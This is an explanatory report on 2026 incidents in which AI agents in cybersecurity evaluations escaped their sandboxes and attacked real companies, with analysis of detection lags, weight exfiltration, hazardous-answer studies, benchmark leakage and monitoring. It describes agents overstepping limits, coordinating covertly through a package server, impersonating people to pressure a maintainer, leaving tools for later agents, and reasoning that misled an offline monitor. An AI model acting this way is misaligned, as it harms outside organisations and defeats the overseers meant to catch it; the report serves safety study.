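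All the incidents involved cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The model runs as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself with tools such as a command line. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, it must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

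Released models usually run with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and actions. Testers switch the classifiers off because otherwise a test would partly measure them instead of the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that switching them off is safe only with proper containment, meaning limits on what the tested system can reach.

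In such a test, an agent may attack the targets inside the exercise, but an attack on anyone else is a constraint violation. Each incident has four important dates: when the agent acted, when the first signal reached the testers, when they recognised what had happened, and when they responded. The detection lag is the time from the act to recognition.

### Early warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet. They got out through a shared internal package server, which they could access to download software.

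According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first wrote an unexpected file to this server on 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that should have had no contact with each other.

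By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. This first signal came more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but training and testing continued.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, a set of cyberattack tasks, gained administrator access to the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the server late on 4 July.

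The crash led to a second alert on 5 July. This time responders found that agents had taken control of the server. The responders shut it down, withdrew the agents' credentials, and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses fixed. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says its staff had detected the intrusion earlier that week and attributes it to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

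On 19 July, at 12:03 Universal Time, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own research systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took over part of the test infrastructure. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Two of them matched credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in, which revealed the link between the two incidents. The full shutdown took longer, because OpenAI found one more version of the model family running on 29 July.

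Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own account. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, investigated how the agents behaved, but their remit did not include OpenAI's detection and response.

### Why a visible signal was not enough

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to recognise the problem before the break-in, on about 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. A plausible reason is that cyberattack tests are supposed to produce traffic that looks like an attack, so staff who trace an alert to such a test may consider it explained. In July, responders treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired the server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message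 board or understand why it mattered, although other employees had seen it in May and June.

A violation is therefore detected only if it leaves a sign and someone interprets the sign correctly. The detection probability q is the product of the probabilities of these two steps. Suppose 90% of violations leave a sign and staff correctly interpret a third of the signs. Then q is 0.3, and 3,000 clean tests put the upper bound on the violation rate at 0.33%, compared with 0.11% if staff interpreted every sign correctly. A laboratory that checks only whether its alarms go off will not measure how often staff interpret them correctly.

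### Old transcripts at Anthropic

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for between 12 and 16 weeks.

In all three cases, the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the test environments.

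In the first incident, a real company's web address matched the name of the fictional target. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, and the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

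PyPI's security software removed the package automatically. This was the fastest detection in any of the incidents, but it came too late for the 15 systems. It also did not lead anyone to Anthropic, because the software had identified the package only as malicious, not as the result of a failed AI test.

On 27 July, Anthropic told two of the three affected organisations about the unsafe actions. Neither had noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. Waiting for complaints would not have revealed the actions, at least up to that point.

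In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. The research model wrote the same about its target and then stopped its attack. Anthropic had these statements in its transcripts from the day of each run, but apparently nobody read them until July. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

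The July search also missed a case. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic explains that the AI agents it used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a break-in during one of them in January, and the break-in had gone unrecognised for six to eight months.

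Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four known incidents are a little like violations planted to test the search, but finding all four is only weak evidence that the search is reliable. A search with a 47% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of violation could be harder to find.

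### One supplier and several developers

Irregular also ran tests for Meta and Google. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's system. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Irregular called it the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. According to press reports, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the victim's internal environment. The radio station WUWM (2026) reported that Meta would not give further details of what the model did.

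Google confirmed in mid-September that its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies in May. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that the models reportedly retrieved no information.

Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular informed the affected developers in late July. Google's detection lag was therefore about 8 to 13 weeks. Constantin dates all the incidents at Irregular to May, which would give Meta a similar lag. But Anthropic dates two of its own incidents to January and April, so the date for Meta is uncertain.

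Constantin also lists OpenAI among the four developers, for incidents in Irregular's test environments. Those incidents were separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. The four companies' tests shared a fault, although they had looked like independent checks. The fault affected a test as early as January, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of it until Anthropic's review in July.

### A faster alarm at the UK AI Security Institute

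The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs in which agents using seven models had to attack a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

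In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public also suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines. At most three days passed between the unsafe actions and this response, almost all of that time before the alert.

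The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test itself. It also depended on the agent's use of an anonymity network, which stands out more than ordinary web traffic. An agent that did the same things over a normal connection might have continued for longer.

These actions began four days after OpenAI's incident became public and two days after Anthropic suspended its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic published its account, which named Mythos 5, on 30 July, two days after AISI's alert.

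### The lags compared

The table lists OpenAI's package server and Hugging Face separately because OpenAI detected the problem at its package server without recognising that it would lead to the one at Hugging Face.

| Incident | Act | First signal to the testers | Recognition | Response | Detection lag | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, package server | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | Server shut down on 5 July | 9 days | OpenAI's monitoring |
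| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | About 26 May, from earlier activity | 20 July | Tests stopped from 19 July | 7–9 days | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April onward | 23 July | 24 July | Tests stopped on 23 July, victims informed from 27 July | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic's reviewers, although PyPI had removed the package |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | August | Victims informed, search widened | 6–8 months | Anthropic's staff |
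| Google | May | Late July | Late July | Public confirmation in mid-September | 8–13 weeks | Irregular |
| Meta | May, according to Constantin | Late July | Late July | Public statement on 5 August | 8–13 weeks if the act was in May | Irregular |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 28 July | All runs stopped within an hour | Up to 3 days | AISI's monitoring |

The two organisations with working alarms found out about the unsafe actions within days, while those that depended on old transcripts or on a supplier took months. Seven rows are too few for a firm comparison, and the incidents differed in other ways. For example, OpenAI's agents caused a server crash, which is easy to notice.

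The table also makes detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out violations that no one has found yet, including recent ones that take a long time to find. If a violation in November 2026 took as long to find as Anthropic's from January, no one would find it until about June 2027.

### What one run leaves for the next

Unlike the drone flights, the tests at OpenAI and AISI were not separate trials, because agents left things behind that later agents used.

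At OpenAI, the message board outlasted the individual runs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Further groups of agents, which OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, found a working board with shared tools and leaked credentials. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of success so that the others could learn from the results.

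On 19 July, a different internal model in a separate test found access material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to regain administrator access.

Such effects can also persist in the model itself. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was being trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI rebuilt the package server on 6 July, but this model's agents set up a new board on 8 July, the day after tests resumed. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply as training went on. The review does not prove that the first board caused the second, but if training had rewarded this communication, wiping the servers could not have removed the habit from the model.

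At AISI, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. This material was outside AISI's systems, so staff needed GitHub's help to remove it.

In the earlier example, the laboratory could expect 3 violations among its 300 pending tests. Suppose the tests run one after another, and the first violation leaves something behind that raises the chance of a violation from 1% to 10% for every later test. There is about a 95% chance of at least one violation, and on average about 205 of the 300 tests take place after the first one. The expected total is then about 0.95 + 205 × 0.1, or 21, instead of 3.

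Past results also become less informative, as they do when wear on the drone goes unmeasured. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included an unsanctioned action, but that rate is not a reliable estimate for a fresh test because some of those agents had help from earlier ones.

Separate runs can fail in the same way without coordinating. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its incidents, but four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company because all four had the same misleading target name and the same open connection.

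### Operational failure or misaligned behaviour?

The organisations disagree about how much to blame the test environments and how much to blame the models. Meta attributed its incident to Irregular's misconfiguration. Constantin makes a similar argument about all four developers, saying that a model that attacks systems in what it treats as an exercise is doing what the exercise requires. On this view, the main failure was in how the developers managed their suppliers.

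Anthropic at first largely agreed. In July it said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its reasoning. It later withdrew this judgment and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

The change followed experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as misaligned, mainly because the model's reasoning about the evidence was biased and it pursued the task recklessly.

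In the same experiments, Anthropic reran the situation in which the research model had stopped by itself, which had been the most reassuring part of the July account. This time the model continued the attack in most cases. Testers therefore can't count on a model to notice a violation and end it before they do. Opus 4.7 responded more to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and attacked much less often after Anthropic added them.

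OpenAI describes its incident as misaligned behaviour in a rare combination of circumstances: impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. There is good evidence for the first circumstance. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway.

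AISI says its investigation has found no real-world harm from the behaviour, but that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding. The software developer Willison (2026) introduced the report with "It happened again" and noted that the safety filters had been off.

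Meta's critics raised concerns about detection as well as containment. In a letter to the company's chief executive, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked whether Meta could spot abnormal behaviour in real time and how it decides to reduce safeguards for a test.

Google did not disclose its incidents when it learned of them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company felt public disclosure was not required. Google confirmed the break-ins about seven weeks later, after a newspaper had reported them. Disclosure can prompt other testers to look for the same problem. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had gone public, and it found break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed. If OpenAI had kept its incident private, Anthropic's transcripts might have stayed unread for much longer.

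## Would anyone notice copied model weights or leaked hazardous answers?

Most of the 2026 incidents had effects that other people could see, such as a crashed server or a new package in a public registry. A leak of information may have no visible effect. Copying a file leaves the original in place with the same contents, so the tester can't tell by inspecting it whether a second copy exists. As in the example of the online tool, the tester's own system looks the same whether or not the harm occurred.

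People can still discover a copy in two ways. The transfer may leave a record, such as a log of who opened the file or how much data left the network. The recipient may also later use the information in a way that others notice.

### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. A large model's weights can take up about a terabyte. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights on the servers that run models, points out that a thief could also adapt the model or sell access to it at negligible cost.

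The best chance to notice a theft of model weights is while the data are moving. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that moving a lot of data quickly is easier to detect, while a very slow copy may be worthless by the time it is complete. Any detection method therefore makes a thief choose between risking discovery and slowing down.

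Their own method monitors the answers that a model's servers send to users. A separate, isolated system recomputes the answers and measures how far the sent ones differ from what the model should have produced. The same computation does not always give exactly the same result, so small differences are normal and the check can't completely rule out hidden information. For one open model with 30 billion parameters, however, it reduced the amount that could pass unnoticed to less than 0.5%. In their example of a one-terabyte model, copying the model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

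This check protects against someone who has tampered with the servers. Rinberg and colleagues note that it does not help if the model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the answers would then match the recomputed ones. A laboratory testing whether a model misbehaves would need other protection against this kind of leak.

Figures for ordinary computer intrusions give a rough idea of how long a theft might go unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the security company Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise to a group of intruders who remain hidden for longer. For espionage, the median was 122 days, and intruders who used one family of malware stayed undetected for nearly 400. In 52% of the investigations, the affected organisation found the first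 evidence itself.

Suppose an intruder starts copying a model on the first day. If a full copy takes one day, an alarm after 14 days comes 13 days too late. If a full copy takes 200 days, the intruder will have only 7% of the model after 14 days, 61% after 122, and all of it well before day 400. Slowing a theft therefore helps only if someone detects the intruder before the copy is complete.

These intrusion figures may not apply to AI tests. They leave out undiscovered intrusions and include criminals who reveal themselves by demanding a ransom, which a thief of weights has no reason to do. They also measure how long an intruder remained undetected, whereas someone who needs only one copy can leave as soon as it is complete. But a model under test works in an environment that the tester controls, and its transcripts record what it does, so detection could be much faster than in an ordinary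 intrusion. That would happen only if someone reads the transcripts, which at Anthropic took months.

No case of a model under test removing its own weights seems to have been publicly confirmed. Anthropic states that Claude did not do so in the three incidents it disclosed in July, and that the test infrastructure had no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. If this separation worked, it is better evidence that no weights were copied than the lack of an alarm, because the model could not have reached them. But Anthropic had also believed that those tests had no internet access, so its statement about the separation is only as reliable as the checks behind it.

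If nobody notices the transfer, the first sign may come from an outsider who finds that another company's model closely resembles the original. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test for this. The developer compares the order in which the original model saw its training texts with the probabilities the suspect model assigns to those texts. A correlation indicates that the suspect model derives from the original, even if someone has since trained it further. The test doesn't help if the thief uses the copy only in private.

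It also doesn't show when or how the weights left. The developer needs old logs to work that out, and many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. At least half of the espionage intrusions in Mandiant's figures lasted longer than that, so even a developer with proof of theft might not be able to trace it to a particular test.

The developer can't undo the theft either. Changing passwords prevents further access but does not remove the copy, and deleting one copy does not show that no others exist. The main protection is therefore to make copying harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights in a small number of locations, but warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. Commercial services often need the opposite arrangement. *CloakLM* explains that they spread models across rented chips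 and shared data centres in many places.

### Hazardous answers

Developers and governments want to know whether AI makes it easier for people with little training to do dangerous work in biology or chemistry. To find out, researchers run uplift studies, in which some participants can use an AI model while others have only the internet. The researchers know that information is being transferred, because the study requires participants to read the model's answers. But they cannot see what someone does with an answer years later.

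In a study covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights evaluated an unreleased model (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and completed a survey about their age, citizenship, education, and military and organisational affiliations. Staff vetted every registrant by hand, and the final study included 527 participants. The vetting was meant to find people with the right level of scientific knowledge, so it gives little indication of what they might do with the answers.

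The researchers controlled the sessions more closely. Each facilitator supervised about 5 to 15 participants, nobody carried out any of the plans, and participants knew the model only by an alias. The alias kept them from identifying the developer, but it also meant they could not tell a later investigator which model had given an answer.

The model gave material help in one of the four weapon domains. The developer then retrained it and updated its content filters, and in a repeat test it no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. These changes protect future users, but they cannot change what the roughly 350 participants with access to the original model had already read.

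In a laboratory study, researchers can also make the materials harmless. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. The virus they used cannot cause disease, and the researchers designed the tasks so that they did not connect biologically into one dangerous process. Participants had to be adults with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and they had to complete safety training and follow the study rules. The eligibility criteria did not include a background check. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, but participants could use them only during study hours and on devices that logged their activity.

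An ethics board approved the study, and an advisory board with experts in biosecurity and national security assessed the risks of publishing it. The last follow-up was on the final day, so the study could not detect anything participants did with their new skills afterwards.

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory also used a harmless substitute. According to the laboratory, AI guided nonexperts through modifying bacteria to produce insulin. The resulting paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), notes that formal ethical review may not be compulsory for studies without US federal funding, but recommends it anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, adds that laboratory work can injure participants and acknowledges that very long studies are not always feasible before a model's release.

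Computer-based studies rely more on logs and promises. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions, some of which took up to 13 hours. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The testing platform recorded all queries except those to one research tool, for which participants had to submit the output themselves. The researchers could not rule out that some participants also used AI elsewhere. They left operational details out of the published paper, which limits what readers can learn but does not affect what participants learned.

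Following participants for longer would not solve the problem. Suppose researchers followed the 350 people in Gupta and colleagues' study for ten years, were certain to detect any misuse, and found none. By the rule of three, the misuse rate could still be as high as 3/350, or about 0.9%. For a weapon that could cause mass casualties, even one misuse in 10,000 participants might be far too many. Showing that the rate is below that would require about 30,000 participants, and the study would expose all of them to the hazardous answers.

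The added risk may still be small, because participants could have learned much of the same material elsewhere. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the participants with AI access gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty, and many of the models they used were already public. In the laboratory study, 4 of 77 participants with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it. But those models were from mid-2025, and the argument is weaker for an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, since a participant may not be able to get the same answers elsewhere.

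If a participant did misuse an answer, the first sign would probably reach the police, a hospital or a public health agency, not the laboratory that ran the study, and possibly years later. To trace the misuse to the study, investigators would have to identify the person as a former participant, obtain the study's logs if they still existed, and show that the knowledge had not come from a textbook, a course or another AI model. The laboratory can correct the model and withhold dangerous details from publication, but participants may still remember what they read.

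### Test material in later training data

Zhang and colleagues also asked their participants not to share the test questions, because a test becomes much less useful once people can look up the answers. A few participants still found complete questions from two public test sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the sets early. Leaked questions can similarly end up in AI training data.

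Much of a language model's training text comes from the web, where people post whole test sets, discuss individual questions, and publish transcripts of models trying to solve them. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a group of French and English language models, found that some filters meant to select high-quality text also increase the proportion of leaked test items. This may be because exam questions resemble good educational writing.

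Test authors can make leaks easier to find by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files. Developers can then exclude documents that contain it. If a model reproduces the string, at least one document containing it has probably entered the training data. The blog post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and several Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.5, have reproduced a canary string. Google filters its data by looking for the text of specific test questions rather than for canary strings. This can catch questions copied without the string, but it misses tests that Google did not think to look for.

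A model may reproduce the string without having seen the test, because blog posts about AI evaluation sometimes contain it. People also often copy the questions without the string, so a model that doesn't reproduce it may still have trained on them.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence from four base models, which have not yet been adapted to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question and reference answer exactly, ignoring spacing and capitalization. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and repeated a typo from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

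The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This method could exaggerate the effect of the leaks, because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. But it could also understate the effect, because the strict matching rule misses items that a model has memorised in different words.

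Models used as agents can also learn what a hidden grader checks. In the same study, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden grading rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. For example, when the researchers asked it to list its instructions for a music task, it gave the exact vocal ranges the grader would check, although the instructions did not mention any. *Benchleaking* also cites an earlier audit in which the model continued to apply such a rule after the auditors changed the task to contradict it.

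A leak can do more harm to a safety test than inflating its scores. A model that has learned what the grader looks for may pass without being safe, so the leak can make later violations harder to detect.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that it grows the more often a leaked text appears in the training data, but can fade as training continues. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added copies of a mathematics test to the training data of small models. Further training on fresh data weakened the effect, and the models memorised long solutions less easily than short ones.

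In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025), by contrast, more training data did not make models noticeably less likely to favour leaked sentences. The timing of the leak may explain part of the difference. The speech researchers mixed the leaked text randomly into the whole training set, so the models could encounter it until the end of training, whereas in the other studies fresh text came after the leak. The studies also measured different things, and a model can still favour a leaked sentence after it has lost the ability to answer the corresponding test question.

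Published transcripts of AI tests could affect how later models behave, as well as how they score. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model gave misaligned answers to 45% of one set of questions. Adding training documents about misaligned AI raised this to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. In both cases, the added documents made up about 1% of the training text. A few transcripts from a failed test would be a far smaller share, so their effect is probably much weaker, but the experiments did not measure it.

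Researchers who examine a later model are usually the first to notice a leak, but they can do so only after a developer has trained the model and given them access, which may be months or years after the leak. They can often trace the leak to a particular test easily because exact wording and typing errors are distinctive, but these do not show who posted the material or which copy the developer used. Test authors can replace the leaked questions, and developers can remove them from the training data of future models. This repairs much of the damage, but it does not correct decisions already based on the inflated scores.

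## How reliably does monitoring detect a violation while a test is running?

Monitoring software can detect some violations within seconds, but its reliability depends on what it checks for and how much weight it gives the model's own account. When Anthropic ran its monitors on transcripts of three of its 2026 incidents, those built after the incidents caught the behaviour reliably. Its system for reviewing records afterwards would probably have missed the most serious incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that its targets were simulated.

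### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

An AI agent acts through tool calls, such as commands in a terminal. A blocking monitor checks each call before it runs and can stop it. An offline monitor reads the record after the call has run. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies usually monitor offline, with a separate AI model flagging suspicious transcripts and human reviewers deciding whether the activity is concerning.

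Some systems raise an alarm during the run without blocking anything. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, but the two steps could still take an hour. At that day's average rate, agents could read about 170 stored secrets in that time.

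Safe exploration needs feedback before the next decision. An agent may act again within seconds, so only a blocking monitor is sure to provide that feedback in time during a run. An offline monitor can at best inform the choice of the next test.

Even a blocking monitor gives different feedback from the cameras that tracked the drone, because it predicts whether an action would be harmful, whereas the cameras measured what had happened. A shield also judges actions in advance, but it has a proof to support its judgments and the monitor doesn't. The monitor also usually returns only a yes or a no, so the absence of a flag shows little about the safety margin.

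According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company previously monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier finds either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human.

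### The replay of three incidents

Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents involving Claude Mythos 5, the internal research model and Claude Opus 4.7, but did not replay the January incident. One monitor was the classifier behind "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for autonomous coding. It denies dangerous actions and gives the agent a reason, and the agent can then try something else. Another monitor, which ran offline, consisted of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a filter for false alarms.

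| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: actions blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor: actions flagged | About 1% | Incident flagged, no percentage given | About 50% during the attack |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% | None | Not reported |
| Cyber classifiers: turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |

For the newly built blocking monitors, Anthropic gives no percentage and states only that they catch these behaviours reliably.

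Auto mode did worst on the research model, perhaps because the attack looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

The cyber classifiers, which protect Anthropic's public models against misuse, did well for a less useful reason. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), on the instructions, which describe a cyberattack. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged many turns from before the models had reached the internet. They detect hacking, which the exercise requires, and cannot show when the target changes from a fictional company to a real one, so they would have prevented the incidents only by stopping the tests.

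OpenAI's production classifiers would likewise have flagged high-risk answers in the ExploitGym test. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews certain tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The instructions and software of OpenAI's public coding agent could also reduce attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the baseline rate. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the break-in if the team had stopped the run, but staff did not stop the run after the alert of 27 June.

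The companies ran these replays themselves. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside the company could test its claims about production safeguards while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can now try their own monitors on that incident.

### How the model's reasoning misled the monitor

In a hacking exercise, whether a command is a violation can depend on whether the target is real. The offline monitor had to judge this from a transcript in which Mythos 5 repeatedly got it wrong. The model's reasoning described the evidence as part of a simulation in 72% of its actions and clearly identified it as real in only 1%.

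Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident without the preceding context, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, however, the model dismissed signs that the systems were real. When security companies' scanners installed its malicious package, for example, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. The monitor accepted this account and concluded that the attack was permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

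Without the reasoning, the monitor would have missed the research model's incident. It flagged the incident only because the model eventually recognised a real company and wrote about the harm; the commands and results alone triggered no flags. A laboratory could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate a flag from either version. This would have caught both cases but raised more false alarms. Anthropic has added another offline classifier with instructions aimed at such incidents.

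Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions gave further reason to doubt its statements. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tool produced a signal that they were real. Because the tool can produce false explanations, Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model had unstated doubts.

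The record of what an agent did can also be wrong. In the OpenAI incident, Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

### From flagged actions to detected violations

None of the percentages in the replay is the detection probability q, because they count actions and not whole violations. If a monitor flags each action independently with probability f, the chance that it flags at least one of n actions is

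1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The Mythos 5 run had 1,881 actions, so with f = 1% the monitor would almost certainly raise at least one flag, and about 19 on average. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. Staff could mistake a few scattered flags for false alarms, and an offline monitor may see only a small sample of the actions.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, reports that the offline monitor sampled 25% of important tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of the traffic in which the cyber incidents occurred. The next table shows what these rates would mean if the system sampled actions independently, with Opus 4.7's attack counted as about 150 actions.

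| Incident | Actions the monitor would flag | Chance of sampling at least one at 0.2% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, with reasoning | 19 | 4% | Over 99% |
| Mythos 5, without reasoning | 940 | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 75 | 14% | Nearly 100% |

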